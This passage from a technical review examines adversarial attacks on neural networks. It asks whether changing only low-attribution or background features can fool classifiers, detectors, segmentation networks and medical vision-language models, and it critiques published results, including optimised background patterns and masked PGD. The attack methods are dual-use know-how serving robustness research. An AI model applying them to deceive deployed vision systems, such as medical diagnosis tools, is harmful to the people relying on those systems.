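Finding one abductive explanation takes little computation for some classifiers, including decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers (Marques-Silva, 2022, *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*). It is much harder for neural networks. Huang and Marques-Silva report that earlier methods could handle networks with up to about 20 ReLUs when the features could take any value. By considering only inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, they handled aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs. These networks have only five input features, yet the time limit was 80 minutes per query, and larger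 values of $\varepsilon$ took longer.

Image networks have far more features. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) tested the established tool VeriX on images of digits at different sizes. The paper used a network with only two hidden layers of 50 units so that fewer queries would time out.

De Palma and colleagues extended the guarantee to networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, partly by changing what counts as an explanation. They sort features into three groups: "invariants", which the verifier has proved safe to free; "counterfactuals", for which it found a change that flips the decision; and "unknowns", for which it ran out of time. The guarantee requires freezing both the counterfactuals and the unknowns, even though the counterfactuals may be more informative.

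Boumazouza and colleagues produced sufficient sets for a ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, on CIFAR-10. Their sets are minimal only with respect to the bounds, so an exact verifier might free more features. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and none of these results approaches the scale of a modern classifier for full-size photographs.

### Attribution based on verified bounds

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, use the same kind of bounds to calculate attribution scores. Let $U(S)$ be a verified upper bound on $-m$ over all allowed perturbations that leave the features in $S$ unchanged. Their method, EVA, scores a group of features $u$ by how much freezing it lowers this bound:

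$$\text{EVA}(u) = U(\varnothing) - U(u)$$

This covers every perturbation in the range, whereas other methods sample only a few. If $U(S) \le 0$, it also proves that the attack fails when $S$ is frozen.

The scores themselves don't guarantee that the attack is impossible. Suppose the three-feature classifier again has a margin of 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. With exact bounds, all three features score 0, because freezing any single feature still leaves a way to flip the decision. But $U(\{1, 2\})$ is −1, which proves that features 1 and 2 together are sufficient. To know whether the top $k$ features block the attack, you have to calculate the bound for that whole set.

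EVA took 1.29 seconds to explain 500 handwritten digits, compared with 335 seconds for the attack-based method of Hsieh and colleagues. Better bounds also gave better explanations on the digits, by all four quality measures used. Full verification required too much computation for ImageNet, so Fel and colleagues sampled perturbations to estimate the range of values in a late layer and calculated bounds only from there on. Samples can miss the extremes, so this version lacks the guarantee.

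### How much has to be frozen

A sufficient reason can be too large to be useful. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) computed abductive explanations for 3,755 predictions on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. For small neural networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units, the explanations had a median of 15 features and a mean of 19.7, while contrastive explanations for the same predictions had a median of one feature. The size of an abductive explanation depends a lot on the classifier, since boosted trees trained on the same datasets needed a median of 8 features to guarantee a decision.

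Explanations can be larger for images. For one handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard explanation that De Palma and colleagues could compute covers a large part of the image. Some of those pixels are included because the verifier's queries timed out, so a perfect verifier might find a smaller set.

But sufficient reasons can be large even when the bounds are exact. The earlier linear classifier had a margin of 2, with 1,000 features of weight 0.05 and 9,000 of weight 0.01. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, at most 6,375 features can be free, all of them weak, so the other 3,625 have to be frozen, including all the strong ones. If the budget is halved to 4/255, freezing 250 of the strong features is enough.

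A guarantee for a small range may need few features, but it applies to only one input and doesn't cover a larger perturbation or a different norm. Izza and Marques-Silva argue that certifying a constant decision around every input is futile. With continuous features, any classifier that predicts more than one class has inputs right next to a decision boundary.

When pixels can take any value, a good image classifier should have large sufficient reasons, meaning that many pixels must be held fixed to guarantee its output. If holding a few pixels fixed guaranteed the output "horse", someone could paint a car over the rest of the picture and the classifier would still output "horse". The attack would be provably impossible, but only because the output wouldn't depend on most of the image.

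## How much harder is it than changing the influential features?

Freezing the influential features makes the attack harder by an amount that depends mainly on the ranking, the number of frozen features and the norm. In an early direct measurement on large photographs, Hsieh and colleagues found that freezing the features ranked highest by their best methods forced the attacker to use perturbations 50% to 75% larger than freezing the same number of features at random. They used the $L_2$ norm. The increase would probably be smaller under $L_\infty$, where many weak features can have a larger combined effect.

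### The cost of freezing the top features

Hsieh and colleagues tested a small network for handwritten digits, a ResNet for ImageNet photographs and a classifier that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. For each model, they drew 100 random examples and ranked the features by several methods. They used PGD to estimate the average restricted robustness under each ranking.

For the images, they did this at nine values of $k$, from 5% to 45% of the features, and scored each ranking by the area under the resulting curve. All the curves cover the same range of $k$, so a 50% larger area means the perturbations were 50% larger on average.

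Freezing any features makes the attack somewhat harder, so a random ranking serves as the control. The earlier linear classifier has 1,000 features of weight 0.05, 9,000 of weight 0.01 and a margin of 2. An attacker who may change every feature needs an $L_2$ perturbation of 1.08. Freezing 1,000 features at random raises this to about 1.14, and freezing the 1,000 strong ones raises it to 2.11. Only the difference between 1.14 and 2.11 is due to the ranking.

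These are the areas for the two image classifiers. The "influential" columns come from the opposite test, in which the attacker may change only the top $k$ features.

| Ranking | ImageNet, remaining features change | ImageNet, influential features change | Digits, remaining features change | Digits, influential features change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 27.13 | 45.53 | 88.00 | 91.72 |
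| Integrated gradients | 26.01 | 46.28 | 85.98 | 91.97 |
| Expected gradients | 26.88 | 48.82 | 93.24 | 91.05 |
| Occlusion | 22.29 | 58.46 | 74.14 | 104.38 |
| SHAP | 18.25 | 60.02 | 75.48 | 101.49 |
| Random | 17.98 | 56.11 | 64.44 | 193.75 |
| Greedy-AS (their own) | 31.62 | 43.97 | 98.01 | 82.81 |

On ImageNet, freezing the features with the highest gradient scores gave an area of 27.13, about 51% more than random freezing. It may seem odd that the simplest method did so well, but there is a good reason for it. If the margin is linear, the smallest successful $L_2$ perturbation of the remaining features $R$ has length

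$$\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in R} w_i^2}}$$

where $w_i$ is the slope for feature $i$. To make this as large as possible, you freeze the features with the steepest slopes, so no other set of $k$ features would protect a linear classifier better. Networks aren't linear, but the perturbations are small enough for the starting slopes to remain informative. The gradient therefore finds the features that an $L_2$ attacker would most like to use. That doesn't make it the best explanation of the decision.

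Another possible reason, according to Hsieh and colleagues, is that the gradient has no baseline and can give black pixels a high score. This fits occlusion's weak result on the digits. But in their tests, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline came close to the raw gradient on both datasets, so the baseline can't be the only reason.

SHAP's area on ImageNet was 18.25, only 1.5% above random, which could easily be chance with 100 images. Changing only SHAP's top features took a larger perturbation than changing random ones (60.02 against 56.11). By this measure, SHAP's ranking was close to useless on large photographs, although it beat random freezing by 17% on the digits. The number of features may explain the difference, because a sample of feature subsets that is adequate for the 784 pixels of a digit may be far too small for a large photograph. If so, the poor result reflects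 noise in estimating the Shapley values, not a flaw in the values themselves.

Greedy-AS, which Hsieh and colleagues designed, came first with 31.62. It starts with nothing frozen and freezes another 5% of the features in each round. It picks the features whose freezing should raise the restricted robustness most, based on 5,000 random combinations with other features. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that its first place is unsurprising, because the method optimises the same quantity that the test measures. It could also be picking sets on which PGD happens to perform poorly, since PGD supplied the estimates it optimised.

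Greedy-AS gives a rough idea of how well anyone can choose which features to freeze. It selects them specifically to obstruct the attacker, which takes about 136 seconds per photograph, but raised the necessary perturbation by only 76% over random freezing. A simpler version that judged each feature alone reached 21.16, well below the raw gradient, because it missed features that matter only in combination.

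For the questions, they froze up to five words. The areas were 1.71 for random words, 1.97 for the gradient and 2.13 for Greedy-AS, so by this measure the best ranking made evasion about a quarter harder than freezing random words did.

None of these figures compares the attack with an unrestricted one, because the curves start with 5% of the features frozen. For a linear classifier, random freezing alone would raise the perturbation needed by 3% when 5% of the features are frozen and by 35% when 45% are. The restriction therefore probably makes the attack somewhat harder than the comparison with random freezing suggests.

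### Why the two columns can't be compared directly

With the gradient ranking on ImageNet, the area was 27.13 when the unimportant features were changed and 45.53 when the influential ones were. Evading the classifier seems to have been easier by changing the unimportant features.

But the two attackers had different numbers of features to work with. At $k$ = 5%, the remaining features outnumber the influential ones 19 to 1, and at 45% they are still the majority. The sets would be equal in size only at 50%, just outside the range that Hsieh and colleagues measured. This difference in size has a large effect, because even when the features are ranked at random, the areas differ by a factor of three (17.98 and 56.11).

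Comparing each set with a random set of the same size is fairer. On ImageNet, with the gradient ranking, changing the remaining features took 1.51 times the perturbation that changing equally many random features took. For the influential features, the ratio was 0.81. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.9 for ImageNet, and the same calculation gives 2.9 for the digits and 3.0 for the questions.

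| Gradient ranking | Remaining features, relative to random | Influential features, relative to random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.51 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| Digits | 1.37 | 0.47 | 2.9 |
| Questions | 1.15 | 0.38 | 3.0 |

After correcting for the number of features, low-ranked features took roughly two to three times as much perturbation as high-ranked ones. The correction is crude, because each area averages over sets of many sizes, and it applies only to $L_2$.

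An attacker doesn't have to correct for the number of features in each group. Someone who avoids the few influential features can change all the others, and on ImageNet this larger group was the easier target. On the digits the two groups were about equal, though with the Greedy-AS ranking the influential features were easier to attack, at 82.81 against 98.01 for the others.

### Weighting features instead of freezing them

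Shirian and Vadaei didn't freeze anything, but one of their control experiments steers the shared $L_1$ budget away from the pixels with the steepest gradients instead of towards them. They allowed an average change of 4 brightness levels (out of 255) per value and capped the change at each location at about 12 levels. The attacker maximises

$$J(\delta) = L(x+\delta) + \frac{\lambda}{d\,b}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(M_i - 1)\,|\delta_i|$$

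Here $L$ is the usual classification loss, $b$ is the average budget and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. (The actual formula replaces $|\delta_i|$ with a smooth approximation.) The importance $M_i$ comes from the size of the correct class's slope at the original image, rescaled to average 1 over the image.

Subtracting 1 turns the importance into a reward or a penalty for changing the pixel. Each unit of change brings a reward of 2 for a pixel with an importance of 3, and a penalty of 0.6 for one with an importance of 0.4. The attacker will still change a low-importance pixel if that raises the classification loss by more than the penalty.

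Shirian and Vadaei's guided attack beat standard attacks under the same limits on all ten combinations of network and dataset. Averaged over the networks for each dataset, the success rate rose from 13.37% for the best standard attack to 20.25% on CIFAR-10, from 28.15% to 33.76% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and from 31.63% to 44.45% on ImageNet.

The standard attacks put only 10.6% to 11.3% of their total change into the most important tenth of the image, barely more than the 10% an even spread would put there. So an ordinary attack under these limits already makes nearly 90% of its changes outside the top tenth. The guided attack put 19% to 30% of its change inside the top tenth. It couldn't have put much more there, because each location can change by at most 12 levels and the budget averages 4 levels per location, so a tenth of the locations can hold only about 30%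 of the total.

The control experiments used one hardened network per dataset, with 1,000 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 500 for ImageNet. Shirian and Vadaei either removed the importance map, shuffled it at random, or inverted it so that the reward went to the least important pixels. In this table, "share" is the fraction of the total change that fell on the most important tenth of the image.

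| Guidance | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 share | CIFAR-100 success | CIFAR-100 share | ImageNet success | ImageNet share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 10.7% | 23.9% | 10.7% | 24.0% | 10.5% |
| Random | 14.2% | 13.7% | 28.2% | 13.4% | 29.2% | 13.6% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 8.2% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 23.4% | 10.4% |
| Correct | 19.6% | 29.1% | 37.9% | 24.7% | 36.8% | 19.0% |

Even random guidance raised the success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, so part of the benefit comes from distributing the budget unevenly. A penalty on arbitrary pixels may filter out changes that have little effect on the loss, leaving more of the budget for more useful ones. Random guidance did shift some of the change towards the most important tenth of pixels, even though a shuffled map contains no information about where those pixels are.

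Inverted guidance did 5.1 points worse than correct guidance on CIFAR-10, 12.0 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 13.4 points worse on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was still better than no guidance and about as good as random guidance. On ImageNet it was slightly worse than no guidance, by three images out of 500.

Inversion discouraged changes to important pixels but did not forbid them, so the inverted row doesn't measure an attack that spares the influential features. On CIFAR-10, 8.2% of the change still fell on the most important tenth of pixels. On ImageNet, that share fell only from 10.49% to 10.44%, so the attack didn't spare those pixels at all. With a hard mask, the share would be zero, and the success rate could be quite different.

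All the success rates in the table also depend on a search that misses many adversarial examples. Shirian and Vadaei adapted L1-APGD, an $L_1$ version of Auto-PGD, to the same limits and tried it on one network per dataset. It succeeded on 32.55% of the CIFAR-10 images, 49.19% of the CIFAR-100 images and 69.00% of the ImageNet images, compared with 17.98%, 32.53% and 36.00% for their guided attack. The gaps between correct, random and inverted guidance may partly reflect how much guidance helps a mediocre search, and they could shrink with a better one.

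Concentrating more of the change on the influential pixels didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the success rate peaked at 20.6% with $\lambda$ = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% at $\lambda$ = 1, even though the share of the change in the top tenth of pixels kept rising. An attacker who follows the importance map too strictly gives up useful changes elsewhere in the image.

Targeting the influential pixels succeeds more often than spreading the change more thinly, but it also alters the image more visibly. The guided attack's largest single change averaged about 17 levels, compared with 11 to 14 for the standard attacks, and its images were less similar to the originals on three measures of visual similarity.

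### Changes that the attack didn't need

An adversarial example may contain many changes that it could have done without. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *EG-Booster*, looked for them by editing the results of existing attacks:

1. Score the features of the original image with SHAP.
2. Take the changed features that had a negative score, meaning that they already counted against the correct class, and restore them one at a time. If the classifier goes back to the right answer, put the change back.
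3. If the attack had failed in the first place, make further changes to features with a positive score, within the same budget.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the number of changed features by 36% to 52%, depending on the original attack. The clearest case is the Carlini-Wagner attack, an older method that looks for small perturbations. It had already fooled the network on 99.22% of the images, so almost no changes had to be added, and the editing cut the number of changed features by 52% with the same success rate. The reduction was similar on a hardened CIFAR-10 network. On handwritten digits, it was at most 15%, and for two attacks the number of changes went up because the third step added more than the second removed.

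The experiment shows that about half of the changes were dispensable once the others were in place. Amich and Eshete call these changes "non-consequential", which is too strong, because a dispensable change can still have helped lower the margin. Suppose ten changes each lower the margin by 0.3, taking it from 2.0 to −1.0. Undoing any three leaves the margin still negative, at −0.1, although all ten contributed equally.

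Amich and Eshete tried to restore only features with negative scores, so the results also don't show whether evasion depended more on features with positive scores.

EG-Booster's assumption that negative features aren't worth changing is also doubtful, because a feature that already counts against the correct class can often be made to count against it more. With the margin $2x_1 - 4x_2$ and the input (1, 0.1), the scores are 2 and −0.4. EG-Booster would concentrate on the first feature, which has to fall by more than 0.8 to change the decision. Raising the second by just over 0.4 would also change the decision.

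The third step raised success rates, sometimes by a lot. The success rate of a one-step attack on the digit network rose from 28.20% to 89.71%. But 28.20% is suspiciously low for an undefended network, since Goodfellow and colleagues had fooled a digit network on 89.4% of images with a single step. Some of the improvement probably came from repairing a weak attack. Where the original attack was strong, as with $L_\infty$ PGD on CIFAR-10, the gain was only about one percentage point.

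A companion study, *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (Amich and Eshete, 2021), scored the features after the attack instead of before it. It used SHAP for images. For tabular data, it used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input. It counted a change as an error if the changed feature still had a positive score for the original class. Across eight classifiers, an average of 36% of the changes were errors. In 45% of the adversarial examples, fewer than half of the changes supported a wrong answer by this measure.

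This measure can count a change as an error even when that change lowered the margin the most. Suppose the margin is again $2x_1 - 4x_2$ and the attacker moves the input from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.2). The margin falls from 2 to −0.2. Lowering $x_1$ accounts for 1.4 of that drop and raising $x_2$ for 0.8. But $x_1$ still has a score of +0.6 for the original class, so the measure counts the more effective change as an error. The 36% is therefore not a good estimate of how many changes were useless. Amich and Eshete also warn that LIME and SHAP can give slightly different scores from one run to the next.

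They then repeated the attacks, changing only features that had a positive score beforehand. The classifiers' average accuracy under attack fell from about 21% to 8%, and the share of errors fell from 36% to 16%. This is decent evidence that features supporting the correct class are better targets, at least for simple attacks that don't follow gradients. We can't tell from this how much the top $k$ features matter, because the attacks changed features with tiny positive scores as readily as those with large ones.

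### Attacks prepared on another network

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could work on the target directly. An attacker who has to prepare the perturbation on a substitute network must also make it transfer to the target, and the influential features may matter more for that.

The Feature Importance-aware Attack, which Wang, Guo and colleagues introduced in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2021), deliberately targets them. It works on an inner layer of the substitute network. Let $A_j(x)$ be the activations of that layer and $\bar g_j$ the slope of the correct class's score with respect to each one, averaged over many copies of the image with random pixels removed. The attacker then looks for the perturbation within the budget that minimises

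$$\sum_j \bar g_j \, A_j(x+\delta)$$

Lowering this sum weakens the activations that support the correct class and strengthens those that oppose it. The averaging is meant to remove slopes that reflect quirks of the substitute and leave mostly those related to the object in the picture. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that the resulting images fooled networks they hadn't used in the attack, including hardened ones, more often than earlier transfer attacks.

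Their explanation is that different networks rely on much the same parts of an object, so an attack that damages those parts also tends to affect other networks. If that is right, an attack that leaves them intact has to depend more on details that each network treats differently, and it should transfer less well.

The support for that conclusion is only indirect, however, because the "features" in this attack are inner activations, each of which draws on a patch of the image. The attacker may change any pixel, so some of the damage to an influential activation could come from pixels that an attribution method ranks low. The budget also matters. Crawford and colleagues found that successful perturbations with a larger budget rarely depended on the quirks of one network, so sparing the influential pixels might not prevent them from transferring to other networks.

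A substitute also makes it harder to know which of the target's influential features the attacker has left unchanged. Carter and colleagues found that the pixels sufficient for one network were of little use to another network of the same design. If the attacker freezes the substitute's top $k$, some of the target's influential pixels will probably change, and the attack may succeed because of those changes. To test whether the three-step attack transfers, a researcher would also have to rank the features on the target and count only the successes that left the target's top $k$ unchanged.

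## What happens when only the background of an image is changed?

Changing only the background can often fool an image classifier. A black-box attack in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (2020) changed only pixels outside the object's bounding box and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

The background is a convenient substitute for "non-essential" features because a person can recognise a horse in front of almost anything. A box or an outline around the horse is also enough to identify the background, so no attribution method, baseline or choice of $k$ is needed.

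But the background can have high attribution. The Fisher vector classifier that relied on a source tag in the corner of horse photographs is one example. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, cite earlier work in which networks reached high accuracy even when the object was absent. A background-only attack and the three-step attack therefore freeze different pixels:

| Pixels | Background-only attack | Three-step attack |
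|---|---|---|
| Object, high attribution | frozen | frozen |
| Object, low attribution | frozen | may change |
| Background, high attribution | may change | frozen |
| Background, low attribution | may change | may change |

A background-only attack may succeed because it destroys something the classifier relied on, such as the tag. That wouldn't show that altering low-scoring features can change the classifier's decision. The masks in the experiments below came from boxes, outlines or predictions of where people look, not from an attribution ranking, so this explanation usually remains possible.

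### Freezing the object

The simplest version allows no change inside the object's bounding box and keeps the usual budget everywhere else. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) describes such an attack, which changed about 49.1% of the pixels. The altered images looked almost identical to the originals. A box is a crude mask, though, because it also protects the background in its corners and sometimes cuts off part of the object.

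Ordinary attacks already change the background a lot. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) compared the average location of the changes in several attacks with the location of the main object. Most of the attacks searched the whole image, especially under norms such as $L_\infty$, which put little or no limit on the number of changed pixels. Classifiers, however, respond most strongly where there is an object. Masking out the background stops some of these attacks, so the background changes must contribute to their success.

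How an attacker measures the size of a change also affects which parts of the image the attack changes. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared $L_2$ with LPIPS, a distance designed to reflect how different two images look to a person. On CIFAR-10, the attack that used LPIPS made more of its changes in the background than the attack that used $L_2$.

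### A small budget for the object and a large one for the background

Tong and colleagues set the two budgets explicitly in their dual-perturbation attack. In their illustration, each value on the object can change by up to 4/255 and each value in the background by up to 20/255. If $\delta_F$ and $\delta_B$ are the foreground and background parts of the perturbation, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta) + \lambda\, G(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_F\| \le \varepsilon_F \ \text{ and } \ \|\delta_B\| \le \varepsilon_B$$

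The first term is the usual classification loss. The second discourages large changes that could make the background so strange that people look at it first. $G$ is the share of human gaze that a model called DeepGaze II predicts will fall on the foreground, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The foreground typically covers 50% to 60% of the image, so a share well above 0.5 means the object still attracts most of the attention. The search is masked PGD with a separate step and projection for each region.

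They tested the attack on three sets of images:

- ImageNet-10, with ten classes and images of 224 × 224 pixels.
- A subset of STL-10, also with ten classes, at 96 × 96 pixels.
- Segment-6, with six classes taken from the COCO collection of photographs, at 32 × 32 pixels. These images are too small for DeepGaze II, so the attack on them leaves out the gaze term.

The first two have only 100 test images each, so one image is worth a whole percentage point.

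On ImageNet-10, Tong and colleagues adversarially trained a network against $L_2$ perturbations of size 2.0. Its accuracy fell below 10% when they allowed perturbations of 2.0 on the foreground and 20.0 on the background. With $L_\infty$ budgets, this network was only marginally more robust than an undefended one once the background could change by 20/255 or more. The altered images also fooled other networks more often than ordinary PGD examples did.

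In most cases, DeepGaze II predicted that the foreground would receive more than 0.9 of viewers' gaze, and a moderate increase in $\lambda$ raised this share without weakening the attack much. But the same model was used to compute both the term that the attack maximised and the score for the result, so only a test with human viewers could confirm that people overlook the changes.

It is also hard to tell how much of the attack's effect comes from the location of the changes and how much from their size, since the background budget was ten times the one used in the network's training. Suppose the margin is linear, the absolute slopes add up to 100 over the object and 20 over the background, and the budgets are 4/255 and 20/255. Each region can then lower the margin by about 1.57, so the background accounts for half of the possible reduction with only a sixth of the total sensitivity. Swapping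 the two budgets would separate location from size, but heavy noise on the object can make the image ambiguous to people too, as it did with the bears.

### Training against large background changes

Tong and colleagues propose a defence called AT-Dual, which is adversarial training with dual-perturbation examples. It needs a foreground mask for every training image but none at prediction time. This is sensible, because if the defence had to find the object before classifying the image, an attacker could also try to fool the program that finds it.

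AT-Dual improved accuracy against the dual-perturbation attack by up to 40% over ordinary adversarial training (presumably percentage points, since the baseline was close to zero). It also did up to 20% better against ordinary $L_2$ PGD at budgets above 3.0. Some improvement at large budgets is expected, because AT-Dual had trained on much larger perturbations. AT-Dual lost relatively little accuracy on unaltered images.

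Tong and colleagues then plotted the gradient of the loss for a few unaltered images. The object's edges were sharper and the background was less noisy with AT-Dual than with ordinary adversarial training, so they conclude that the network depends less on the background. These plots are raw-gradient attributions, so the training seems to have increased the overlap between the two kinds of "non-essential" features, those in the background and those with low attribution, at least in these examples.

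They also tried randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes a vote. On Segment-6, with 100 copies and a noise level of 0.5, accuracy fell from 61.7% to 13.7% with budgets of 4/255 and 20/255, and to 1.9% when both budgets doubled. Part of the loss came from close votes, for which the classifier gives no answer. Classifying a single noisy copy, which always produces an answer, gave 19.8% accuracy at the smaller budgets.

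### Replacing the whole background

Some researchers set no limit on how much the background can change. Malik and colleagues used an image generator to repaint everything outside the object in 5,505 ImageNet photographs, selected because the object had a clear outline. For the adversarial version, they adjusted the generator's inputs to raise a classifier's loss, and classifiers' performance fell by 68.71% on average. Their other new backgrounds, which did not target a classifier, caused an average drop of 13.64% compared with a baseline method.

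Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, looked for a single background pattern that would work for many different photographs. Their main target was object detection, in which a network has to locate the objects in an image as well as name them. (An attack in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) had already disrupted detectors with faint background patches, but it made them separately for each image.) If $M$ is 1 on the objects and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

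$$x^* = x \odot M + P \odot (1 - M)$$

Here $P$ is the pattern, which can have any valid pixel values. Lian and colleagues optimised it on COCO's training photographs to lower the detector's confidence, so that it would find nothing. They have revised the paper since 2024, and the figures here come from a version that cites work from 2025.

Lian and colleagues tested 19 detectors. For comparison, they also filled the backgrounds with random noise. The table gives the mean average precision of five detectors on COCO's validation photographs. This score runs from 0 to 1, rising when a detector finds the right objects and falling when it reports false ones. Each pattern was made for the detector in that row.

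| Detector | Original background | Random noise | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.661 | 0.574 | 0.360 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.457 | 0.446 | 0.209 |
| RetinaNet | 0.556 | 0.454 | 0.368 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.594 | 0.480 | 0.385 |

The noise column is effectively an occlusion test of the entire background. YOLOv5x kept 86% of its score without the original background, so the background contributed fairly little by that measure. An optimised pattern in the same place reduced its score by 62%. For RetinaNet and Cascade R-CNN, noise alone caused just over half of the total drop in score, so the optimisation added less.

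Most of the objects the detectors still found were surrounded by other objects, such as a phone in front of several people or passengers inside a bus. The attack leaves all labelled objects untouched, so it has little background to change near objects like these.

Lian and colleagues also displayed the patterns on an LED screen, placed a bottle of cola in front of it and filmed the scene. When the screen showed random noise, a detector based on the Swin Transformer found the bottle in 99.3% of the frames, so losing the original background barely affected it. When the screen showed a pattern made for that detector, it found the bottle in 4.3% of the frames.

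Other detectors depended more on the original background. Faster R-CNN found the bottle in every frame with that background, in 43.3% of frames with noise and in 13.8% with its own pattern. Lian and colleagues repeated the screen test on YOLOv5 with a person, a car, a cup and three kinds of fruit. At the default confidence threshold, YOLOv5 found each of them in at most 4.5% of frames.

Lian and colleagues' results support their claim that the patterns transfer well between models, but only for some pairs of detectors. On the COCO photographs, the pattern made for RetinaNet lowered Cascade R-CNN's score to 0.404, almost as low as the pattern made for Cascade R-CNN did. The pattern made for YOLOv5x lowered RetinaNet's score only to 0.431, compared with 0.454 for noise. In the screen test, a pattern made for the detector SSD was much less effective than noise, and Faster R-CNN found the bottle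 in 98.9% of frames with it.

A simulation with a rotating 3D car gave equally mixed results. YOLOv3 never detected the car when the pattern was behind it, but detected it in every frame when the pattern was on the car itself. This suggests the pattern works specifically as a background. But with the pattern behind the car, Faster R-CNN detected the car in 97.2% of frames, and YOLOv5x detected it in all of them. Lian and colleagues also report effects on classification, segmentation and pose estimation, which they illustrate mostly with examples from other YOLO models.

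### Changing labels from a distance

A segmentation network gives every pixel its own label, such as "road" or "car", so researchers can measure how far the effect of a change travels. Nakka and Salzmann did this in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2020), using street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The attacker could change only static regions, such as roads and buildings, and tried to make the network label moving objects, such as cars, as the nearest piece of background.

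They compared five networks. FCN, the oldest design, labels each pixel mainly from its surroundings, while the others use a wider area. When each value could change by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, the attack relabelled 29% of the targeted pixels on FCN and 85% on both PSPNet and PSANet.

Nakka and Salzmann then required the changes to stay a minimum distance from any moving object, in images of 512 × 1024 pixels. They allowed much larger changes, up to 0.5 per value. The table shows the share of targeted pixels that the attack relabelled. The search stopped once this share reached 90%, so no network could score higher. The first column measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones on unaltered images, with 1 being perfect.

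| Network | Overlap, unaltered images | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 0.66 | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 0.64 | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 0.67 | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 0.73 | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 0.72 | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

They explain this by saying that wider context lets a distant change affect how the network labels the object. If a pixel's label depends only on the image within a certain radius, the pixels within that radius are a sufficient reason for the label. Networks that use wider context have a larger radius. FCN's 0% at 100 pixels fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

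Four of the five networks (all except DRN) share the same underlying image network, which makes the comparison more convincing. Nakka and Salzmann also conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more vulnerable. But DRN was easier to attack than FCN despite being slightly less accurate on unaltered images, so context seems to be a better explanation than accuracy.

The attacker doesn't need to change the whole background. When Nakka and Salzmann restricted the changes to the most sensitive 5% of the static pixels, the attack still relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels on PSANet, compared with 1% on FCN. On PASCAL VOC, it relabelled 69% on PSANet and 12% on FCN.

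Malik and colleagues seem to find the opposite. In their tests, detection and segmentation models were more robust to new backgrounds than classifiers were, and they note that these models use the relation between object and background. But they compared models that do different tasks, while Nakka and Salzmann compared networks that do the same task and attacked each one directly. Using context may make a network more reliable in an unfamiliar scene while also giving an attacker more pixels to use.

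### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, MRI scans and photographs of skin. A segmentation program marked the region that mattered for the diagnosis, and the attack changed only patches outside it, by at most 16/255. Ghosh and colleagues prepared the changes on other models, without access to the models they were testing.

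A language model then judged the answers, giving high scores to diagnoses that were wrong but plausible. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL-8B, 0.75 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.68 on BioMedLlama-Vision, a specialised medical model. The best of five earlier attacks scored 0.69, 0.66 and 0.62 on the same models. These scores can't be compared with the success rates for classifiers, because they don't measure the share of diagnoses that were wrong.

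The attack includes a term that shifts the model's attention from the diagnostic region to the altered background. Without this term, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.55 on the Qwen model and from 0.46 to 0.27 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. The attack therefore works partly by making the model rely more on a background that a doctor doesn't need for the diagnosis. Reducing the perturbation budget to 4/255 also weakened the attack, lowering the score on the Qwen model to 0.43.

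These comparisons vary the attention term, the budget and the wrong answer the attack aims for, but not the location of the changes. They don't show how well the attack would have worked on the diagnostic region with the same budget, or whether the altered patches had low attribution to begin with. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to isolate the background in this way, for either vision-language models or vision transformers.

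## What changes when the features must obey rules?

When features must obey rules, many of the perturbations that a gradient search finds produce inputs that cannot exist. Attacks on photographs rarely have this problem, because each pixel can take any value in its range regardless of the other pixels. In a table, a network record or a program file, some features are categories or whole numbers, some are calculated from others, and some are ones the attacker cannot change.

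Let $V$ be the set of inputs that obey the rules. The search for the restricted robustness then has one more condition:

$$x+\delta \in V$$

This condition only removes candidates, so rules can raise the restricted robustness but never lower it.

### A flow record that cannot exist

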